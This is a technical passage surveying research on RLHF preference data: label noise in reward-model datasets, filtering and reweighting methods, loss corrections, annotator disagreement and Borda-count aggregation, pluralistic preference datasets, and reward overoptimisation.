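*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) tested the effect of random label errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a growing share of pairs. It used four public datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the AI-labelled UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena, and the safety-focused PKU-SafeRLHF. The reward models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each model kept when 30% of the labels were swapped.

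| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Arena votes | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The paper describes performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong, but its own figures show the models losing between 5% and 21% of their peak accuracy. Those percentages also understate the damage, because guessing gets half of all pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would achieve 71% of that peak, and a 21% loss would leave the model at 55% accuracy (computed here). Most of the other results still show considerable tolerance of label error.

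As the derivation implies, the predicted probability that the chosen response was better moved towards 0.5 as the share of swapped labels grew, while mostly staying on the correct side. This happened with fewer swapped labels for HH-RLHF and the Arena votes than for the other two datasets, and Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF contained more errors to begin with. The algebra supports this explanation. Each round of random errors multiplies $p - \tfrac12$ by $1-2e$, where $e$ is that round's error rate. If a dataset starts with 25% errors and 30% of its labels are then swapped at random, the combined factor is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as for a single error rate of 40%.

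Swapping labels also improved calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. On UltraFeedback, expected calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of labels were swapped. Random label errors should make a well-calibrated model underconfident, so the improvement means the original model was highly overconfident. A team that looks only at calibration could mistake noisy labels for good ones.

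Since the swaps were random, the experiment can't show how well a reward model copes with errors that favour one kind of answer.

Larger datasets gave only small gains. The gains were largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling of the data, and the 7-billion-parameter models gained less than the smaller ones. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score, and training on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. These results suggest that the main weakness of these datasets is a poor match between their prompts and the test, or errors that lean in one direction. Random errors average out, so if they were the main problem, more labels should have helped steadily.

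Shen and colleagues also tested whether reward models learn more from pairs of very different responses than from pairs of similar ones. They turned each response into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content) and trained models either on pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 or on a random sample of the same size. The 350-million-parameter model often did better when trained on the dissimilar pairs, but the choice made little difference for the larger models. Embedding similarity is a rough guide to how much a model can learn from a pair. Two answers to the egg question that differ only in the cooking time have nearly the same embedding, even though the cooking time determines which is right.

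### How noisy are public datasets?

Pan and colleagues estimated the label noise in five datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a trained classifier confidently predicts a different one. Their estimate for each dataset is the fraction of samples flagged.

| Dataset | Annotator | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
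| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit replies) | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The 48% figure for SHP in the last row may only mean that the classifier learned almost nothing from that dataset, because a classifier that couldn't predict the labels at all would disagree with about half of them. The figure doesn't show that nearly half of the labels are wrong. The paper also gives few details of how its researchers ran the program.

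The gap between the top three rows and the bottom two probably comes from the type of feedback in each dataset rather than from careless annotators. The first three datasets have ratings or severity levels for single answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons. Pan and colleagues model single answers, so they may well have split each comparison into a chosen answer marked good and a rejected answer marked bad. But the chosen answer may be the better of two poor ones, or the rejected answer the worse of two excellent ones. Judged alone, such an answer would look mislabelled even if the annotator had chosen correctly.

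The low figures may also be misleading, because a classifier can only flag errors that conflict with a pattern it has learned. If annotators consistently overrate confident false answers, the classifier learns to predict those labels and flags none of them, so the method misses the errors that can reverse the ranking.

Agreement between annotators gives a different estimate of label error. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that found 73% agreement for general instructions. If every pair had a right answer and two annotators erred independently at the same rate, 73% agreement would mean each was wrong about 16% of the time (computed here). The true rate would be higher if annotators shared mistakes, and lower if some disagreements reflected differences in taste. Measuring noise in the strict sense would require the same annotators to reconsider their labels carefully, which none of these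 methods does.

### Filtering and relabelling at scale

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the largest published attempt to clean preference data. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of these, and models handled the rest.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Before it began, a language model wrote a description of each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and a guideline for judging it. Annotators then checked a starting set under a strict protocol. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run to see whether it worked. They could consult AI models but had to make the decision themselves.

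1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs that AI judges had labelled, and choose the best checkpoint on the human-verified pairs.
2. Find the human-verified pairs that this reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. For each, retrieve similar pairs from the unchecked pool, up to eight for a wrong prediction and fewer for a right one. A correct prediction made with 90% confidence brings in only one.
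3. Have several AI judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Combine repeated verdicts from each judge, and then the verdicts of different judges.

In the second stage, the researchers applied the best reward model to the remaining tens of millions of pairs. They kept a label if the model scored the chosen response higher. Otherwise, the AI judges decided, again using human-labelled examples. The researchers also trained a "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs alone. Under a rule that required less labelling, they kept a label if it agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model or the AI judges. About five million pairs passed this rule without new labelling. They also tried reusing discarded pairs by swapping the chosen and rejected responses.

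An ablation on an earlier, 16-million-pair version shows what each part contributed. The scores are averages over reward-model benchmarks.

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Same, plus swapped pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, plus swapped pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

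Adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs in the second stage did not improve the reward model over its starting point. But training on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Training on all the public datasets together gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

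Filtering without human guidance raised the score by about two points over the original labels, and filtering with guidance raised it by about seven. The quality of the human work also mattered. In a test on the first round, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the written descriptions and 3.2 with the full protocol, which included search and other tools. The subsets that the annotators labelled already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, and asking people to look again without giving them the means to check may do very little.

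Separate reward models trained on each public dataset also show that the share of flagged labels is a poor guide to a dataset's usefulness. The model trained on HelpSteer averaged 61.7 and the one trained on UltraFeedback 68.8, although Cleanlab had flagged fewer labels in HelpSteer. Size and variety of prompts probably explain more of that difference. A harmlessness subset of HH-RLHF gave the lowest average, 44.8, and only 41.9% on a test of general human preferences, where chance is about 50%. Random noise cannot push a model below chance, so the model must have learned something systematic from those labels that conflicted with the test, perhaps a preference for refusals. The annotators may have labelled the data correctly for the purpose they had in mind.

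The curated data also helped in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 52.3 on four chat benchmarks when trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 49.0 when trained with the same team's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model. The new reward model's training data was both cleaner and far larger, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The company that built the dataset ran all of these tests.

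### Does a filter remove hard but correct labels?

A filter that keeps a label only when a reward model agrees with it removes the correct labels that could have fixed the model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model and the labels are each right on 80% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 64%, kept | 16%, removed |
| Model wrong | 16%, removed | 4%, kept |

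Filtering raises the share of correct labels from 80% to 94%, but half of the removed labels were also correct. Those were all on pairs that the model misjudged, so only wrong labels remain on those pairs. Since every remaining label matches the model's existing predictions, further training on them can make the model more confident but does little to correct its mistakes. Swapping the labels on the removed pairs instead of dropping them amounts to relabelling the whole dataset with the model's predictions, which leaves 80% of the labels correct, the same as before filtering.

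A filter of this kind can therefore improve on the labels overall only if it is more accurate than they are or uses information they lack. Liu and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge random samples of the pairs that different filters had kept or swapped.

| Reward model used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
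| Two earlier Skywork models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model, trained on human-verified pairs | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

The objection holds for an ordinary reward model. When the earlier 8-billion-parameter model contradicted a label, people sided with the original label 43% of the time. Adding a second model of the same family hardly helped, presumably because the two made similar mistakes. The objection is much weaker for the gold model, since people sided with the original label in only 12% of the pairs it swapped. The ablation supports this, since adding swapped pairs raised the score by four points when people had guided the filter and by only 0.3 when they had not.

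These agreement rates leave the question open for hard pairs. Pairs on which two reward models agree are probably easier than average, and 86% to 92% is well above the 73% agreement between annotators in earlier work. The researchers did not report the number of pairs or break down the results by difficulty. The checkers may also have followed the same guidelines as the gold data's annotators, and so had the same blind spots.

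Tests of the finished models suggest that the pipeline did not remove most of the hard cases. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the style of the answers favours the wrong one, the earlier Skywork model scored 49.3% and its successor scored 86.5%, though both were built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. But the pipeline's first stage selected pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes and sent them for relabelling, which counteracts a filter's tendency to remove hard cases. The gain may owe more to that step than to the filtering.

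Filters based on disagreement between people, such as the outlier removal in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, can also discard hard but correct labels.

### Learning a weight for each pair

A filter gives each label a weight of one or zero, according to whether it looks right. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, instead learn a weight for every pair from its effect on the finished reward model. The method needs a small set of trusted comparisons, called the target set. With $\ell_i$ for the Bradley-Terry loss on pair $i$ and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the reward model minimises

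$$L^w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

All weights start at one. The researchers train the reward model for part of a run, often 5% to 10% of it, and measure its loss $L'$ on the target set. They then compute the metagradient, which tells them how $L'$ would have changed if each pair had counted slightly more during those training steps. If a larger weight would have raised the target loss, they lower the weight, and otherwise they raise it:

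$$w \leftarrow \big[\,w - \eta\, \nabla_w L'\,\big]_+$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the bracket sets negative weights to zero. Training continues from there with the new weights, and after a complete run it starts again from the original model. The method performed much worse when it looked back over segments of only about one training step, which may explain some earlier failures of learned weights.

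In the main experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from 155,577 votes by Arena users. The target set held 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding, labelled by qualified people or checked against known answers, and the test set held another 6,796. Learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best of the baselines that score each pair's usefulness and keep only the highest-scoring pairs. In another run, the loss was 0.557 with learned weights and 0.663 without them.

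A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of 0.693, so unweighted training on general votes was only slightly better than guessing by this measure. Even a loss of 0.578 corresponds to a typical probability of 56% for the correct choice (computed here). Loss can fall because the model ranks more pairs correctly or because its margins become less overconfident, so these figures don't show how many more pairs it ranked correctly.

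When the selection baselines kept very few pairs, their selections skewed towards longer responses and the loss rose sharply. A reward model trained on such a selection could learn to use length as a shortcut. This is another way a filter can introduce a systematic error while removing other errors.

The researchers also tested two kinds of suspect labels. In one test, they mixed in up to 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. These hurt ordinary training most when there were few human votes. Learned weights restored performance in almost all cases, and the weights on the bot votes fell during training. In the other test, Gemini 3 Flash labelled some of the pairs, agreeing with the original human votes 68% of the time. Without weights, training on 45,000 human votes alone worked better than adding 110,000 Gemini labels to them, but the weighted mixture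 did best.

The method needs a lot of compute, since it took at least four complete training runs before it clearly beat less demanding methods given the same compute. But the weights can be reused. In one version, a simple function with 4,609 parameters computes each weight from embeddings of the prompt and the two responses. The researchers fitted this function with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and it still lowered the loss when they applied it to new votes and to reward models of up to 7 billion parameters.

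A correct label can still get a low weight. A good vote on a poem, for example, may get one because it does nothing for a reward model meant for mathematics. Usefulness is measured against the target set, so if that set's annotators overrate confident answers, the weights will favour training pairs that encourage the same mistake. If the target set's labels are sound, the method can handle systematic errors in the training data, because its evidence comes from outside that data. All seven authors are affiliated with Hiddenweights or Arena, and Arena supplied the votes, so an independent replication would be valuable.

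### Correcting the loss

A team that knows its error rate can also keep every label and change the loss. The aim is a corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ that, averaged over random errors, equals the ordinary loss on the true label. With $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ and $\Delta$ for the margin in favour of the labelled choice, this requires

$$(1-e)\,\tilde\ell(\Delta) + e\,\tilde\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta)$$

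The same equation must hold with the sign of $\Delta$ reversed. Solving the two together gives the debiased loss:

$$\tilde\ell(\Delta) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\Delta) - e\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2e}$$

When 30% of labels are wrong, the corrected loss gives the recorded choice a weight of 1.75 and the opposite choice a weight of −0.75. If 66% of labels favour the first answer, this loss is lowest when the model predicts a 90% preference for that answer, which is the true preference.

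The drawback appears when each pair has only one label. Because $\ell(-\Delta) = \ell(\Delta) + \Delta$, the debiased loss equals $\ell(\Delta) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\Delta$, which is the ordinary loss plus a term that falls at a constant rate as the margin widens. Across many similar pairs, the wrong labels limit how wide the margin gets. But a reward model large enough to memorise individual pairs can lower this loss without limit by widening its margin on every label, including the wrong ones.

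A safer version applies the errors to the model's prediction instead. The loss is then $-\log\big(e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(\Delta)\big)$, which is also lowest at the true preference but can't fall without limit. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin towards the labelled choice when $e$ is 0.3 (computed here).

| Model's margin for the labelled choice | Ordinary | Debiased | Errors applied to the prediction |
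|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (agrees strongly) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| −3 (disagrees strongly) | 0.95 | 1.70 | 0.06 |

The safer version gives almost no weight to a label that contradicts a confident prediction. It therefore acts as a soft filter and, like filtering, can underweight hard but correct labels. The debiased loss has its largest gradients on labels that contradict confident predictions. Both formulas also work for DPO, with its implied margin in place of $\Delta$.

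Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets and compared the safer version, which they call F-correction, with their own method, SelectiveRM. SelectiveRM drops labels that conflict with those of similar answers. The table shows the mean squared error on unmodified test labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
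| F-correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

The correction helped only a little, even though it is designed for errors at a fixed rate. SelectiveRM did clearly better on two of the datasets. But the flips, as the paper describes them, did not depend on an answer's content, so the test leaves out the kind of error SelectiveRM was meant to handle. The researchers acknowledge that SelectiveRM could fail when errors form a consistent pattern.

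Corrected losses also depend on a good estimate of $e$, and the estimates for public datasets are poor. If the true rate is 10% but a team assumes 30%, a true preference of 90% appears as 82% in the labels, and the correction turns it into an impossible 130%, which drives the margin towards infinity. Assuming 10% when the truth is 30% is less harmful, because the same preference is corrected to 70%, which only makes the margin too small (computed here). Correcting with a single rate cannot repair errors that depend on the content. In the earlier example, confident false answers left the true answer with 42% of the labels. A team that corrected for 30% random errors would estimate the true preference at 30%, and its reward model would favour the false answer even more strongly than without the correction.

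## What happens to the reward model when annotators want different things?

Annotators would still disagree if every label error were removed. When asked for help with a pie crust, a language model might write a guide that explains each step or a short recipe. A beginner will probably prefer the guide, and an experienced cook the short recipe. But a reward model gives each answer only one score, so training has to resolve the disagreement in some way.

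### Why careful annotators disagree

Careful annotators can disagree because they differ in taste, values or expertise, or because they read an ambiguous prompt differently. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such causes in two datasets with several labels per pair, MultiPref (10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs). They called a pair diverging if its annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair.

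| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
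| Refusal because the task seems beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| Mistakes in an answer, which annotators may miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that disagreement comes mostly from individual preference rather than annotator error. The table only partly supports this, because they inferred the causes from the answers, where a difference in length is easy to see whether or not it decided anyone's choice. People also change their minds about the same pair, as the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed, so some of the disagreement over style is probably unsettled taste. A dataset in which each person judges a pair only once can't separate that from lasting differences between people.

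The effect of expertise is just as hard to isolate. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, and found that the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. But chance alone could produce that figure. If all four annotators made independent mistakes 18% of the time and never chose a tie, the groups would disagree on about 9% of such pairs (computed here). The experts also disagreed with each other on half of all pairs. Three AI judges provide better evidence of a real difference, because each agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha could not explain why, but a team that replaces people with an AI judge may get judgments closer to a crowdworker's than an expert's.

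### What one reward model learns from a mixed group

If 60% of annotators prefer the first of two answers, the Bradley-Terry margin is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The margin would be the same if every annotator were nearly indifferent and chose the first answer 60% of the time. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a model trained on such a split will optimise for the majority. The strength of this effect depends on $\beta$. If the reference model finds both answers equally likely, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ (computed here).

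With three or more answers, the majority's favourite can lose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. For $K$ answers to one prompt, it is the average share of annotators who prefer an answer to each of the others:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

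The result assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when its gradient with respect to every score is zero, which requires

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

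The left side is $y$'s expected number of wins under the model, and the right side is the number of comparisons it actually wins on average. Raising an answer's score raises its expected wins, so the scores must rank answers in the same order as the Borda counts.

Suppose 60% of annotators are beginners and 40% are experienced cooks, and each group benefits from three answers to the pie crust question as follows. All figures are invented or computed here.

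| Answer | Beginners | Experienced cooks | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guide | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| Short recipe | 3 | 6 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Ingredient ratios only | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The guide has the highest average benefit, and 60% of annotators rank it first. But the short recipe wins 40% of its comparisons with the guide and all of its comparisons with the ratios, so it has the highest Borda count. The reward model scores the short recipe 0.31 higher than the guide. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that gave all three answers equally often before training would give the short recipe about 95% of the time afterwards.

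Without the ratios, the guide would have come out 0.41 ahead. Nobody prefers the ratios to the short recipe, so including them only gives the short recipe easy wins. Adding an answer to the comparison can therefore change how the other answers rank. Halpern and colleagues warn that this matters for language models, which often write many versions of one answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many similar versions, but it depends on a good measure of similarity.

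If the experienced cooks had valued the short recipe at 20 instead of 6, every comparison would have stayed the same, but the recipe's average benefit would have been 9.8, making it the right winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, however many a team collects. Whitfill and Slocum's proof concerned the relative importance of different prompts, but when annotators want different things, the problem arises even within a single prompt.

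The reward model's learned ranking matches average benefit when individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This is plausible for random variation in judgement, but much less plausible for an answer that only some people need. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less, which seriously harms the few who need it.

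Regression on ratings would recover the average if people use the rating scale in the same way, but it would give more influence to people who hold extreme views or exaggerate. People can also answer comparisons strategically. If the beginners falsely ranked the short recipe last, its Borda count would fall to 0.4 and the guide would win.

Real reward models also share parameters across answers, which can distort the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear reward model can rank answer A below answer B even when every annotator prefers A.

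### Who gives the feedback, and what they see

The Borda count depends on the mix of annotators, so recruiting different people can change the winner. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples of 300 each from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated answers from 21 models available in late 2023.

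In PRISM, the ranking of the models varied with which participants were sampled. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped four places among US participants, another dropped seven in Asia and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be noise, since random samples of 100 people also gave quite different rankings. People in different regions also asked about different things. PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so it can't show directly how two people would judge the same answers.

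The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew a group at random, picked the model it rated highest on average and measured how well that model suited other people.

- Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population poorly.
- In the US data, choosing only men gave worse results for everyone else.
- A group of 100 white participants did slightly better for the US population as a whole than a representative group of 100, but worse for non-white participants. An overall average would have hidden this.

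In the US sample, participants shown the most popular model alongside three others chose it as their favorite at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred another model.

Annotators can't express different preferences if all the answers they compare are alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using answers written to reflect different values. Some participants preferred more traditional answers and others more secular ones, and they also differed in how they weighed security against self-expression. The English answers of 21 language models spanned a range that included only 41% of participants' scores. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional one.

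The solution was a simple prompt that asked one model for four answers representing diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. The researchers then used GPT-4o to label answers according to a chosen value and trained models on the labels. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the originals on that value only about half the time, even when the samples came from 21 models, while those trained on the diverse answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o also scored the results, the experiment shows what a model can learn from the answers but not how well it would serve real people.

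Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers measure disagreement directly. Collecting ten labels per prompt is expensive, since annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

### Taking a majority vote or dropping contested pairs

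Many teams take a majority vote on each pair before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, known as the Copeland rule. In the pie crust example, this correctly puts the guide first. It would still put the guide first if the cooks valued the short recipe at 20, and that ranking would be wrong. The vote also gives a 60% preference the same label as a unanimous one.

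Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on either majority labels or individual labels. They measured how often each model agreed with annotators and how well it identified pairs with strongly diverging preferences. For the second measurement they used AUROC, the chance that a diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a non-diverging pair. Random guessing scores 0.5.

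| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance for each answer | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

With only 500 test pairs per dataset, the differences in accuracy are too small to show which kind of label works better. Keeping every label made the Bradley-Terry model less confident, but it still could not identify contested pairs. This is probably because the model's margin is small both when people disagree and when they agree that two answers are equally good.

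Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found a much larger benefit from keeping every label. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, and training on all of them reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. However, the full dataset was about three times as large as the majority-vote dataset, which could explain some of the gain. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents different groups more fairly.

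Dropping contested pairs avoids choosing a side in the labels, but the reward model will still score those answers during policy training. In the pie crust example, a team that kept only pairs with at least 75% agreement would keep just the comparison between the short recipe and the ratios. The guide's score would then depend entirely on what the model had learned from other prompts. Dropping a pair makes more sense when the prompt is ambiguous, though rewriting the prompt may be better.

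### Keeping the vote shares

A soft label records the share of votes each answer received. A 60/40 split becomes 0.6, which can serve as $z$ in the soft loss described earlier. Soft labels preserve the size of the majority, but training on them has the same minimum as training on every vote separately, so the reward model still combines preferences according to the Borda count.

Vote shares are also unreliable when there are few votes. If opinion is split 60/40, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 28% of the time (computed here). *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) found that with only a few votes per image, an image classifier learned better from individual votes than from shares. With the full distribution of votes, the two methods did equally well.

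Two studies tested soft labels on text classifiers, not reward models, and their results were mixed. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a model detected 70.6% of implicit arguments with soft labels and 60.8% without them, though the training objective also changed. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, soft labels changed which comments the model and annotators agreed on more than they changed the overall level of agreement.

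A reward model can also learn a distribution of scores for each answer, as in the last two rows of the table above. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model that learned a distribution, and scored each answer by its low end, did so on 13.4%, though its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower (66.2% against 68.2%). Using the low end favours answers that few people strongly dislike, so it is more suitable for safety than for tasks like writing poetry.

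### Recording who gave each label

Linking labels from the same person can reveal differences that pooled labels hide. If half of all labels favour each of two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal groups may have firm and opposite preferences. One label per person can't distinguish these cases, but several related labels can, because people with firm preferences will choose consistently. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences under certain assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), however, cites a result that pairwise choices are not enough and annotators have to rank at least three answers.

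An annotator number takes almost no space to store, while detailed profiles create a privacy risk. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms, checked for personal information and prohibited attempts to identify participants, but they acknowledge that some risk remains. A team that only wants to find consistent differences between annotators can leave out the demographic details and keep the numbers, which it can't recover once they are discarded.

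### Training several reward models

Training a separate reward model for each group lets a team serve groups differently, but each model has less data to learn from. *PAFO* (2026) addresses this by training one model on everyone's labels and then continuing training on each minority group's labels. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) fine-tunes only on pairs where the minority's label contradicts the general model. This requires less data but raises the share of labels that are wrong. If a minority's true preferences differed from the general model's on 20% of pairs, and 15% of its labels were wrong at random, 41% of the selected labels would be wrong (computed here).

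Members of the same group may also disagree. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity within each gender, political or ethnic group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A reward model for conservatives or for women would still average over large differences. Grouping people by how they label may work better, but it requires many labels from each person.

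Someone also has to decide which group's model to use, or how much weight to give each one. Critics can fairly object that developers have no special authority to make that choice, but a single reward model also weights the groups, according to who was recruited and how many labels each person gave. If every experienced cook in the pie crust example labelled three times as many pairs as a beginner, the cooks would supply 67% of the labels but make up only 40% of the annotators. Giving each person equal total weight would correct this, but the team would still have to decide whether the annotators should match its users, the general population or the people most affected by a bad answer.

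## How does the feedback data shape the trained policy?

Either a reward model learns from the feedback labels and then scores the policy's answers, or DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Data that suits one method may not suit the other. For example, Melikidze and colleagues found that pairing a large model's answers with a small model's worked for DPO but not for training reward models.

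### What shrunken margins do to training

As shown earlier, random errors in 30% of the labels shrink the margin for a 90% preference from 2.20 to 0.66. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds between the two answers by 1.9 instead of 9. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 brings the factor back to 9.

This repair works only if the error rate is the same for every topic. Suppose 30% of a team's cooking labels are wrong but its coding labels are clean. At $\beta = 0.3$, a 90% preference multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 9 on a cooking prompt and by about 1,500 on a coding prompt (computed here). The policy then becomes nearly certain about coding and will exploit any mistakes the reward model makes there. At $\beta = 1$, the policy learns coding preferences properly but learns little about cooking. Adjusting each topic separately would require an error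 rate for each one, and even the overall rate is hard to estimate.

### Reward overoptimisation

Optimising answers against a reward model improves them only up to a point. After that, the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which is known as reward overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs that the gold model had labelled without error. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

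In best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for its square root, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down later. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a height of $a^2/4b$, so halving $b$ doubles both the height of the peak and the value of $d$ where it occurs (computed here). The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, where the divergence is 5.9, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the divergence is 10.0.

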